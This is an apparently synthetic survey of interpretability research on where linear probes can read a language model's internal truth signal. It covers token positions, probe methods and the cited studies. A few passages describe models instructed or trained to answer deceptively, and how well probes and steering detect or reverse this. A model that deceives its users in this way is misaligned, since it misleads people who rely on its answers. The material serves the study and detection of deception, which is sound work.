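# Which token positions carry linearly decodable truth information in language models

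## Tokens, activations and probes: what it means for a position to carry truth

A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. As it processes the text, it computes a long list of numbers for each word and punctuation mark. Researchers can record these lists and search them for patterns. Around 2023, several groups gave models short factual statements and found that a very simple classifier, using only these numbers, could often tell the true statements from the false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported one of the best-known versions of this result, using the LLaMA-2 models. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to choose which word or punctuation mark to take the numbers from. Most researchers have used the end of the sentence, but some now think that this is the wrong place to look,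 or at least not the only one.

### From a sentence to activations

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT and Llama. The model first splits text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting vector for each one, called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, with each layer adding to the vector at every token position and passing on the sum. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one position and one layer an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 coordinates. An eight-token sentence therefore gives researchers 256 activations to choose from.

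Each layer contains two kinds of block. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at one position using nothing but that vector. Attention mixes positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, each attention head adds this to the stream at position i:

Σ (over all j ≤ i) a(i, j) · x(j) W

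Here x(j) is the vector at position j as it enters the layer, W is a matrix that the model learned in training, and the weights a(i, j) are positive numbers that sum to one. The sum stops at i, so at every layer a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described attention heads as moving information from one token's stream to another's. They also suspected that part of a token's stream is often used for other tokens, so the vector at a full stop may hold much more than the fact that the token is a full stop. In a standard transformer, only attention heads move information between positions (*Sightline*, 2026), but some layers in hybrid models use a different mechanism that also does this.

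### The Chicago sentence, token by token

One of Marks and Tegmark's examples is "The city of Chicago is in Canada." If each word is one token, the sentence has eight tokens, counting the period.

| Token | What the activation there can draw on | Can it hold the truth value? |
|---|---|---|
| The | the word itself | no |
| city | "The city" | no |
| of | a name is probably coming | no |
| Chicago | the subject, and whatever the model has stored about Chicago | no |
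| is | the same, and that a claim about Chicago follows | no |
| in | the same, and an expectation of which place comes next | no |
| Canada | subject, relation and object together | yes |
| . | all of that, and the fact that the sentence has ended | yes |

The "no" entries follow from logic and would hold even for a perfect model. The sentence shares every token up to and including "in" with "The city of Chicago is in Illinois," so the model computes identical activations for both at those positions, at every layer. A classifier that reads the activation at "in" must therefore label both sentences the same, although one is true and the other false. Marks and Tegmark's dataset of cities has one true and one false statement for each city. On complete pairs, a classifier reading "in" or any earlier token gets exactly half the answers right. If a classifier does better at "Chicago" on another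 dataset, the reason is probably a quirk of that dataset, such as some subjects appearing mostly in true statements.

The activation at "in" may still be useful to the model. The model has to predict the next word there, so the activation presumably contains something about where Chicago is. That information helps determine whether the statement is true, but the model can't determine this until "Canada", where attention can bring in information about Chicago from earlier positions and an MLP can detect the mismatch. Even at "Canada", this can't happen before the first attention block, because until then the vector for "Canada" is the same in every sentence.

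Every position after "Canada", including the full stop and any text that follows, could also hold the truth value, because attention can bring it either the information needed to work out the truth value or the truth value itself. But nothing in the architecture guarantees that the model will pass the truth value on. Poulis and colleagues read the final full stop on the grounds that causal attention "ensures" that this position has gathered information from the whole input, though it would be safer to say "allows". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to this reliance on the model to carry a signal to the end. They split "The city of Riga is in Latvia" into a pre-actualized part, everything up to "in", and an actualized part, "Latvia", which gives the statement its truth value and is where they expect the signal to appear.

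The candidate positions are the subject tokens, the object tokens, the final word token and the closing punctuation. Instead of choosing one, a researcher can average the activations over all tokens before classifying them (mean pooling) or score every token and keep the highest score (max pooling).

In the Chicago template, the object and the final word are the same token, so a probe's success at "Canada" leaves open whether the model stores truth at objects or at final words. Reversing the sentence to "In Canada lies the city of Chicago" separates the two. The final word is now the subject, and the object comes before it, too early to hold the truth value. Real datasets contain messier cases. "Exxon Mobil engages in the provision of banking and financial services" ends with "services", which could also end many true statements. One task in Poulis and colleagues reads "Exactly 2 of the following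 cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", so its truth depends on a count across five names.

Activations at the final word and the full stop also differ in what other information they contain. When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from the final word, the main pattern sometimes reflected the word itself, with statements ending in "China" clustering together whether true or false. They mostly used activations from the full stop instead. The term "last token" may refer to either position, depending on the paper.

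### Linear probes

The simple classifier in these experiments is a linear probe. It takes an activation h, multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds the weights and b is a constant. The probe classifies a statement as true when w · h + b is above zero. The vector w is a direction in activation space, called the truth direction, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies. Many researchers subtract the average activation from every example and then drop b.

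There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression searches for the weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible. With y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one, it minimises

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

over the training statements. The difference-in-means method needs no search. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts: w = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

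Difference in means and logistic regression can find different directions even with perfect data. In a two-dimensional example, true statements centre on (1, 0) and false ones on (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature, such as topic, scatters both groups along the diagonal (1, 1), with a variance of nine along that diagonal and one across it. The difference in means is (2, 0), the average shift from false to true statements. Marks and Tegmark prove that for bell-shaped data like this, logistic regression converges on the direction of that vector multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. In this example, that direction is (5, −4), about 39 degrees away. It classifies statements better because it cancels out much of the variation due to topic, but it is a less accurate description of how activations change with truth. This may be why, in their larger models, shifting activations along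 the difference in means usually did more to change the model's verdict, even though the two methods classified about equally well.

Many papers score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. If three true statements score 3, 2 and −1, and three false ones score 1, −2 and −3, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. Accuracy with the cut-off at zero is four out of six. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off because it measures only ranking, with 1 meaning perfect ranking and 0.5 meaning chance.

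An AUROC near 0 means that a probe separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly but ranks them in reverse. Poulis and colleagues found this in layers 4 to 10 when they trained a probe on plain city statements and tested it on versions with "not". At those layers, the probe was evidently tracking something that correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones.

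### Decodable, computed, used

"The model represents truth at the full stop" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

Truth is **decodable** at a position if a probe reading that position predicts the truth of statements outside its training set. The evidence is a held-out score, together with controls. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several controls, including control tasks, in which the experimenter assigns labels at random to measure how much a probe can memorise. For truth, a more worrying possibility is that the probe detects something that only correlates with truth. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a probe could score well by detecting likely sentences. The correlation is −0.63 in the negated versions, which makes them a useful check.

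Decodability means very little if the probe can be arbitrarily powerful. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) showed that, under a mild assumption, a model's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. By the same reasoning, anyone with an atlas can decode the truth of the Chicago sentence from its letters. The paper concludes that researchers should always use the best probe available. This seems like bad advice for finding where a model holds truth, since a strong enough probe would work out the geography itself instead of reading the answer from the model's vectors.

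A linear probe can't always separate true statements from false ones using the average of each sentence's starting embeddings. For example, "Toronto is in Canada" and "Paris is in France" are true, while "Toronto is in France" and "Paris is in Canada" are false. If each name is one token, the true pair and the false pair contain the same tokens, so their total scores are equal for any probe weights w. No linear probe can therefore rank both true statements above both false ones. If a linear probe separates them deeper in the network, the model must have combined city and country somewhere.

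The truth information that a probe reads at one position may have been computed at another. Given "Chicago is in Canada.", the model could compare Chicago with Canada at "Canada" and have attention copy the result to the full stop, or it could bring information about both places to the full stop and compare them there. A probe that succeeds at the full stop in layer 15 is consistent with either. If truth becomes readable at "Canada" several layers before it does at the full stop, copying looks more likely. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a related result in a Gemma model with about nine billion parameters. When the prompt stated a yes-or-no fact outright, a probe could read it by layer 4. When the model had to infer the fact by comparing two numbers in the prompt, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to an AUROC of 1.000. This is decent evidence that the model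 wasn't just copying a prompt token, but it doesn't show where the comparison happened. Finding that out requires blocking or altering the flow of information between particular positions.

A stored truth value is **used** if it affects what the model does next, and only an intervention can test this. The experimenter changes the activation and observes the output, for example by activation patching, which swaps in the activation from a run on a different sentence. Probe scores are a poor guide to the result. In the same Gemma experiments, the direction with the perfect AUROC made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful when added to the residual stream of a version trained to answer untruthfully.

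Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after telling the model to answer deceptively. They broke activations into thousands of component features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to them. The top hundred features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing shared features flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. They tested one model at one layer and read the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, so the numbers may not hold at a full stop inside a statement.

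Interventions can also mislead. If pushing an activation along one direction has no effect, the model may still use truth in some other form. A large effect does not necessarily mean that truth was stored at the position, either. Replacing the activation at "Chicago" with one from "Toronto" may well flip the model's verdict on the sentence, even though that position cannot hold the sentence's truth value. A claim that the model uses truth at a position therefore needs support from both a probe and an intervention.

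### Statements the model reads and answers it writes

In the Chicago example, the model processed a statement that a person wrote. Other researchers probe whether an answer the model generated itself is correct. Marks and Tegmark exclude such cases from their study because they consider "What country is Paris in? France" to have no truth value, since it is not a declarative statement.

Somebody else chose the word "Canada" in the Chicago sentence, so no activation at "in" could settle whether the sentence would turn out true. But if the model answers "Which country is Chicago in?" by always writing its most probable token, the question determines the answer and therefore whether it is correct. A probe on the question's last token could in principle predict this before the model writes the answer, so the argument that ruled out early positions in the Chicago sentence does not apply here. If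 the model picks its tokens partly at random, the question determines only the probability of a correct answer.

Answers also tend to have other words around them. The closest equivalent to "Canada" is the exact answer token, a token that would alter whether the answer is correct if it were changed, and it can appear well before the end of the reply.

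## Probes read at one token of a given statement

### How the end of the text became the default

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued that a model needs to represent whether a sentence was true in order to predict what follows it. In their example, a model that has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to continue by calling this an old misconception, but after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to move on to the other planets. They built a dataset of 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly from tables of facts. They made false statements from the tables by pairing an item with a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They then trained a small neural network with three hidden layers, rather than a linear probe, to label statements as true or false from the activations of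 OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7b. When trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, it labelled 71 percent of statements correctly with OPT and 83 percent with LLaMA-2.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA-30B. They describe the original method as reading the last token, which was presumably the full stop, since every sentence in the dataset ended with one. They argued that because information flows only forward, the activation at "round" will contain any judgement that the model computes and stores about "The earth is round". They ran initial tests at the full stop and at the token before it, found that the choice "did not make much of a difference", and used the earlier token for their full analysis. They gave no figures, so this is weak evidence that the two positions are interchangeable.

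Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, read at the token before the full stop, labelled 81 to 83 percent of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer, without having been trained on that topic. On negated versions of the facts, they were correct only 37 to 41 percent of the time. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to between 53 and 60 percent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in plain statements.

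*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) joined each question to an answer and probed LLaMA-7B at the last token of the combined text. It used 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. It probed the output of each attention head separately, before the model adds that output to the residual stream. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best one, on a head in layer 14, labelled 83.3 percent of held-out pairs correctly. Always guessing "false" would score about 56 percent, because TruthfulQA has on average 4.1 false answers for every 3.2 true ones. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the result shows that truth information is available at the last token, but not which token it came from.

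Marks and Tegmark chose their position using activation patching on LLaMA-2 models. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) cites those results as its reason for reading the same position, the full stop that ends each statement. It mainly studies LLaMA-3-8B and checks its findings on several other models, including Gemma and Mistral, so it also relies on the LLaMA-2 results to choose the position in other model families.

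In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) returned to the argument from attention, but one of their controls shows that the truth value reaches the final token only after training. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, which still let the final token attend to earlier ones, and probed that token on statements about animals. Four kinds of probe reached AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0.

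Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list the convention of reading the last token among the field's flawed assumptions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), however, the last token did significantly better than pooled readings in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse.

### What later work found at the full stop

Bürger and colleagues explained why probes trained on plain statements so often fail on negated ones. They model the activation at the full stop as

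a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. On LLaMA-3-8B, t_G separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 across both plain and negated statements.

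The failure on negation follows from a little algebra. In plain statements, moving from false to true changes the activation by 2(t_G + t_P), and this is the direction that a difference-in-means probe learns. In negated statements, the same move changes the activation by 2(t_G − t_P). On average, the probe therefore scores true negated statements above false ones by

2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

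If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe transfers. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks negated statements backwards.

Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_P accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had chosen in LLaMA-3-8B, each accounted for about 33 percent, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P. This fits the reversed rankings they saw in layers 4 to 10. A claim about what is decodable at the full stop therefore needs to specify the layer.

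Whether probes generalize to negated statements also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six only with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, counted as success, so the bar was low. Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed the probes for such failures. Bao and colleagues take their results as evidence against that explanation and think the weaker models don't represent truth consistently across negation.

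### The Marks and Tegmark statements

Several of these papers, including Bürger et al., Bao et al. and Poulis et al., reuse statements that Marks and Tegmark wrote. The main sets follow fixed templates, so the statements within a set differ mainly in their names or numbers.

| Set | Example | How they made it |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine." | one true and one false statement for each city of over 500,000 people, leaving out shared names and city-states |
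| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." | 354 statements, about half with a wrong translation |
| Number comparisons | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." | 1,980 statements with "larger" and 1,980 with "smaller" |
| Negations | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'." | the city and translation statements with "not" |

The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, without multiples of ten. That leaves 45 numbers, and 45 × 44 gives the 1,980 ordered pairs.

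They also joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For "and", they made each half true independently with probability 1/√2, so the whole statement is true half the time. The rule that truth can't be readable before the last name doesn't always hold for these compounds. By the end of the first half, an "and" statement is already false if that half is false, and an "or" statement is already true if that half is true.

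For the plain city statements, Marks and Tegmark drew each false country with a probability equal to its share of the true statements. Otherwise, countries with many large cities would appear mostly in true statements, and a probe could score well by detecting "China". The balance can't be perfect, because a false statement about a city can't use that city's own country. If a fifth of the cities were Chinese and the rest were spread over many countries, "China" would end 20 percent of the true statements but only about 16 percent of the false ones, and a probe that read only the final word would do slightly better than chance.

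*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well such clues predict truth, using a classifier trained on short sequences of words from each statement, without activations. It scored close to chance on most of the sets. However, a weighted sum over words can solve the number comparisons. In "larger than" statements, a high first number counts towards "true" and a high second number towards "false". Those weights give the wrong answer every time on "smaller than" statements, so the word classifier scored 0.00 when trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones. The published activation probes did little better on this transfer with LLaMA-2-13B, scoring 0.07, but scored 0.55 with LLaMA-2-70B.

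Probes trained on both kinds of comparison did much better, scoring 0.97 on Spanish translations in both models, while the word classifier scored 0.49. Number comparisons and Spanish translations seem to share little that a probe could use except something close to truth. This is probably the best evidence from these datasets that the activation at the full stop contains more than traces of wording.

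Marks and Tegmark built a set of 10,000 non-factual passages to check that their probes weren't just detecting likely text. Each passage ends in either the model's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. Probes trained on these passages did well on Spanish translations, where true statements are also the likely ones, but worse than chance on some sets in which likely statements tend to be false.

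### The final word against the full stop

Marks and Tegmark compared the two end positions using plots, not probe scores. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, without using the labels, and plotted each statement along the top two. True and false statements formed visibly separate groups when the activations came from the full stop at layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B. With activations from the final word, the top two directions sometimes reflected which word it was instead of whether the statement was true, which is how the "China" clusters arose.

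Truth can be linearly decodable at the final word even when a plot like this doesn't show it. Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first two depend only on the final word and have variances of 9 and 4. The third is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a variance of 1. The top two PCA directions are then the first two coordinates, so a plot of them captures about 93 percent of the total variance but contains no information about truth. A linear probe trained on the truth labels puts all its weight on the third coordinate and classifies every statement correctly.

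Large differences between words can thus keep PCA from separating true statements from false ones while doing little harm to a supervised probe. But if a word appears mostly in true statements, the probe will learn to detect the word, which is why the sampling of false countries matters. Variation between words also makes a probe harder to train on little data. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 coordinates per activation and the city set has about 1,500 statements, so a probe can fit chance features of individual country names that don't generalize to new names.

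The full stop is the same token in every statement, so any differences between activations there must come from earlier in the text. This makes plots cleaner and may make probes more reliable, but Marks and Tegmark don't report probe accuracy at both positions. In the translation statements, a closing quotation mark stands between the last word and the full stop, so the token before the full stop may not be part of a word.

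### A colon in place of the full stop

Poulis and colleagues tested whether the particular punctuation mark matters, as part of a study of instructions. They compared bare statements with statements inside a question. In the bare version, "The city of Paris is in France.", the probe reads the full stop. The other version puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and the probe reads the colon. Because the probed token changes along with the instruction, they added a version that ends in "Answer." with a full stop instead of a colon.

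The table gives the cosine similarity between each version's truth direction and the direction from the bare statement. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Before the statement | After it | Token read | Similarity to the bare statement's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | colon | low in early and middle layers |
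| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | full stop after "Answer" | almost the same as with the colon |
| "Is the following correct?" | nothing | the statement's own full stop | high |
| an unrelated sentence | "Answer:" | colon | low in most layers, but higher than with the question |

Swapping the colon for a full stop made almost no difference. The truth directions from the two versions were very similar, especially in the later layers, where truth becomes readable. In this template at least, a truth direction does not depend on one particular punctuation mark.

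The surrounding text had a much larger effect, and for simple city statements the directions from the bare and full versions were almost at right angles. Poulis and colleagues attribute this to the instruction to assess correctness, and note that the opening question alone doesn't produce it. But their results indicate that the effect is largely due to token position. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the activation in the third row is the same as the one at the statement's full stop inside the full template. The first and third rows therefore compare two positions in the same text, the end of the statement and the colon after "Answer", and the truth direction changes between them.

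The question affects the direction at the later position, since replacing the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." brought the direction somewhat closer to that of the bare statement. Poulis and colleagues did not test a prompt with only the statement followed by "Answer:", which would have isolated the effect of moving the probe.

Truth was decodable at the end of every version, so the information was still present in the model. But a probe trained at one position may not work at the other. Probes trained on bare statements performed much worse on plain and negated city statements at some layers when applied to the colon in the full template. The high similarity in the third row is reassuring about the method of Marks and Tegmark, who chose the full stop using prompts that ask for a verdict and then probed statements without such a prompt.

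### Correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt

A more controlled way to examine the end of a text is to keep everything before it fixed. For *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 prompts on transport, medicine and finance, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. One prompt describes a medical emergency in the US and ends with "Dial:", followed by either "911" or "999", the British number. Marín calls this forced-completion probing, because the researcher supplies the answer instead of letting the model choose. Within each pair, any difference between the activations must come from the answer.

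Linear probes on the last token distinguished correct from incorrect answers. Their accuracy peaked between a fifth and a half of the way through the layers, at 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B, 0.82 in Mistral-7B and 0.79 in StableLM-2-1.6B. By the final layer it had fallen to 0.76, 0.75 and 0.72, although with so few prompts the decline was not statistically significant in any single model.

What the probes detected is less certain. Marín included 52 neutral prompts, for which neither answer is factually right, and planned to check that probes do badly on them, but the paper doesn't report that check. The paired activations diverged nearly as much for neutral prompts as for factual ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the lowest cosine similarity was 0.59 for neutral prompts and 0.49 for those that needed a specific fact. Most of the divergence thus seems to come from the two answers being different, rather than from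 one being right. A probe trained on one subject area and tested on another still reached an average AUROC of 0.80 to 0.87 in the middle layers, which suggests that it had learned more than particular answers. This evidence is not conclusive, because there were only three subject areas.

It is also unclear which token the probes read. In LLaMA-2-13B, the average similarity between the correct and incorrect versions at the embedding layer was 0.99. An embedding depends only on the token, and different tokens normally have quite different embeddings. This similarity therefore suggests that the last token was nearly always the same in both versions, perhaps because the tokenizer split the answers into pieces and the last pieces matched. If so, the probes read a position just after the point where the answers differ, and the study is evidence about information carried forward from the answer.

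A fourth model, Qwen2-1.5B, gave similarities above 0.99 at every layer and usable probe results at only one layer, where accuracy was 0.50. Marín suggests that models below about 1.6 billion parameters may lack the relevant mechanisms, but a technical fault seems at least as likely.

### What subject tokens can show

The activation at "Chicago" can show whether the model has anything stored about Chicago, but not whether the sentence will turn out true. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions that separate athletes or films the model can recall facts about from those it can't. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active features from a large learned set.

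These directions came from autoencoders trained on a base model, and changing activations along them altered how readily the chat version of the model refused to answer. The directions also disrupted later attention heads that typically move facts about an entity to the final token.

A signal that the model recognises Chicago is the same whether the sentence ends in "Illinois" or "Canada", so even a perfect detector of familiar cities would classify truth at chance on Marks and Tegmark's paired city statements. But if a dataset's true statements were about real cities and its false ones about invented cities, a probe at the subject could label every statement correctly by detecting familiarity, without any information about where the cities are.

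Recognition should still affect how accurate truth probes are. If the model has no stored facts about a city, it has nothing to compare with the country at the end of the sentence, and a probe at the full stop should do little better than chance. The signal at the subject might therefore predict how reliable the probe at the full stop will be, but not whether it will output "true" or "false". One could test this by splitting statements into two groups by the recognition signal and comparing the AUROC at the full stop.

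Applying an already trained truth probe to early tokens cannot replace such a test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that probes trained on last tokens gave confident scores at "the", "city" and "of", before the statement had made any claim that could be true or false. A confident score at a subject token may mean only that the activation lies outside the range of the probe's training data.

None of these studies trains separate probes at the subject, object, final word and full stop of the same statements and compares the scores. The only evidence for choosing between the final word and the full stop is an informal remark and a set of plots. There is least evidence about objects that come before the end of the sentence, because the city, translation and number templates all put the object last. In a statement such as "Chicago is in Canada, according to the map", the claim is complete at "Canada",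 but the sentence ends on a different word. Probing each token after "Canada" would show how far into the rest of the sentence the truth value remains readable.

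## Probes on answers the model wrote itself

When researchers write the statements themselves, they can make half of them false and put the word that makes each one true or false in a fixed place. They can't control either of these things when a model answers questions in its own words. Researchers then check each reply against a reference answer, and the probe has to predict whether the model answered correctly. The answer may not come at the end of the reply. For example, a model asked for the capital of Connecticut might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" and then describe the city's history, so the last full stop would end a sentence about that history.

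In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared token positions in model-written answers. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic problems, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The models generated free-form answers with greedy decoding. The researchers excluded refusals and trained a logistic regression probe at each position, using the layer that did best on validation data.

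### Locating the exact answer

In the Connecticut reply, the exact answer token is "Hartford", since changing it would make the answer wrong, whatever the model writes afterwards. Finding such tokens by testing each one would mean trying replacements for every token, so Orgad and colleagues used a shortcut. For tasks with a short list of possible answers, they used simple rules to find the answer in the reply. For open questions, they searched the reply for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral-7b-Instruct to copy out the short answer, allowing up to five attempts, and dropped the question if none worked. In a separate check on 1,000 trivia questions, the four models extracted the short answers from their own replies 95 to 99 percent of the time.

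This shortcut uses the reference string as the exact answer in correct replies, but uses whatever another model copied in incorrect ones. If that model tends to copy a slightly longer phrase, the last exact answer token will be a different kind of token in the two groups, and a probe could learn to detect this. A later study, discussed below, had GPT-4o mark the answer in both kinds of reply. Its ordinary probe scored 0.78 on trivia with Llama-3-8B, against 0.82 for Orgad and colleagues, who had five times as much training data. The shortcut therefore probably explains little of their result.

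### Scores along the reply

The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on Math, a set of arithmetic problems.

| Position | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Token after the exact answer | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
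| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

For Mistral, moving the probe from the last generated token to the exact answer raises the probe's score by 0.14 on trivia and 0.18 on arithmetic. For Llama on trivia, it adds only 0.02, and for the base version of Mistral only 0.01 (from 0.83 to 0.84). The gain thus depends heavily on the model, and perhaps on how much the model writes after answering.

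Probes sometimes score higher at other positions than at the exact answer. On a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, a probe on the base Mistral model scored 0.88 at the end of the question and 0.84 at the exact answer. On questions about film casts, a probe on the base Llama model scored 0.82 at the last generated token and 0.80 at the exact answer.

Orgad and colleagues also probed every position from the end of the question to the end of the reply. With Mistral-7b-Instruct, the probes' AUROC was high immediately after the prompt, fell as the reply went on, and peaked at the exact answer. It rose again towards the end of the reply, but not to the same level. The pattern was similar for nearly all the models and datasets.

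A linear probe did worse on the first few tokens after the prompt than at the end of the question, even though those tokens could still draw on the question's end. This is evidence that later positions don't automatically keep information that was readable at earlier ones.

At the exact answer, the probe may partly detect the model's confidence in its words. With the base Mistral model on trivia, the lowest probability that the model gave to any exact answer token predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.85, slightly better than the probe. With the instruction-tuned version, the same measure scored 0.74 and the probe 0.85, so there the probe detected more than this measure captures.

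### Predicting correctness before there is an answer

At the end of the question, the model hasn't yet claimed anything. A probe can still score above 0.7 there if it detects which questions the model usually gets right. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are easy and half are hard, and the model answers 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones correctly. A probe that only tells easy from hard would see easy questions behind 75 percent of the correct answers and 12.5 percent of the incorrect ones. Its AUROC, with ties counting as half, is

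0.75 × 0.875 + ½ (0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875) ≈ 0.81

That is higher than any of the end-of-question scores in the table. A probe at the end of the question has no information about any particular answer, so it must give the same score to two sampled replies to that question even if only one is right.

A probe could score well by picking up simple clues to difficulty, such as prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested a linear probe on the last prompt token, using it to predict whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, while the probe scored 0.881 even after the linear effect of prompt length had been subtracted from every coordinate of the activation. The activation therefore contains more than length, but the extra information could still be about difficulty.

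Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained question-only probes on trivia with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other factual datasets, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. Probe scores tended to be low when a model replied "I don't know", which is consistent with the probes measuring whether the model can answer. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) probed every input token to predict what a model would later do. Probes on the first quarter of the question, when most of it was still missing, were close to chance, and performance jumped near the final token.

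"The end of the question" can mean several token positions, because chat templates add tokens after the user's last word. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) treats all these added tokens as candidates and picks the best combination of token and layer.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, chose a label that belongs to the question and not to any single answer. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated

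H = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

where p(k) is the share of answers in group k. This is the semantic entropy. If all ten answers are "Paris", it is zero. With five "Naples", three "Rome" and two "Berlin", it is about 1.03. Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to separate questions with high entropy from those with low entropy. They compared the last token of the input with what they call the second-last token, the last one in the reply before the marker that ends it. Probes at the end of the reply reached AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes before the reply did only slightly worse, which makes sense for a label that doesn't depend on which reply the model happened to write.

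Adding a passage containing the answer to each trivia question raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26 to 78 percent and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe, here applied at the end of the reply, also predicted lower entropy, although its training data had contained no such passages. It therefore responds to more than the topic of the question. But on a set of biomedical questions, the scores for Llama-2-7B were high even in early layers, probably because the set includes many yes-no questions, which have few possible answers and so tend to have low entropy.

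On datasets left out of training, the entropy probes predicted correctness better than probes trained on correctness itself, by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC depending on the model. This suggests that much of what carries over between datasets is the model's uncertainty. But a false answer can also have low entropy, because a model that repeats the same misconception ten times has an entropy of zero.

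*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) more directly separates information about the question from information about the particular reply. Looped models run the same layers several times. The study trained a probe to predict which option an answer to a multiple-choice question would give, using activations from partway through the answer, before an option had appeared. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 70 percent of the time and the option given only 17 percent. On 214 pairs of answers to the same question that ended in different options, it matched each answer's own option 54 percent of the time, not distinguishable from chance.

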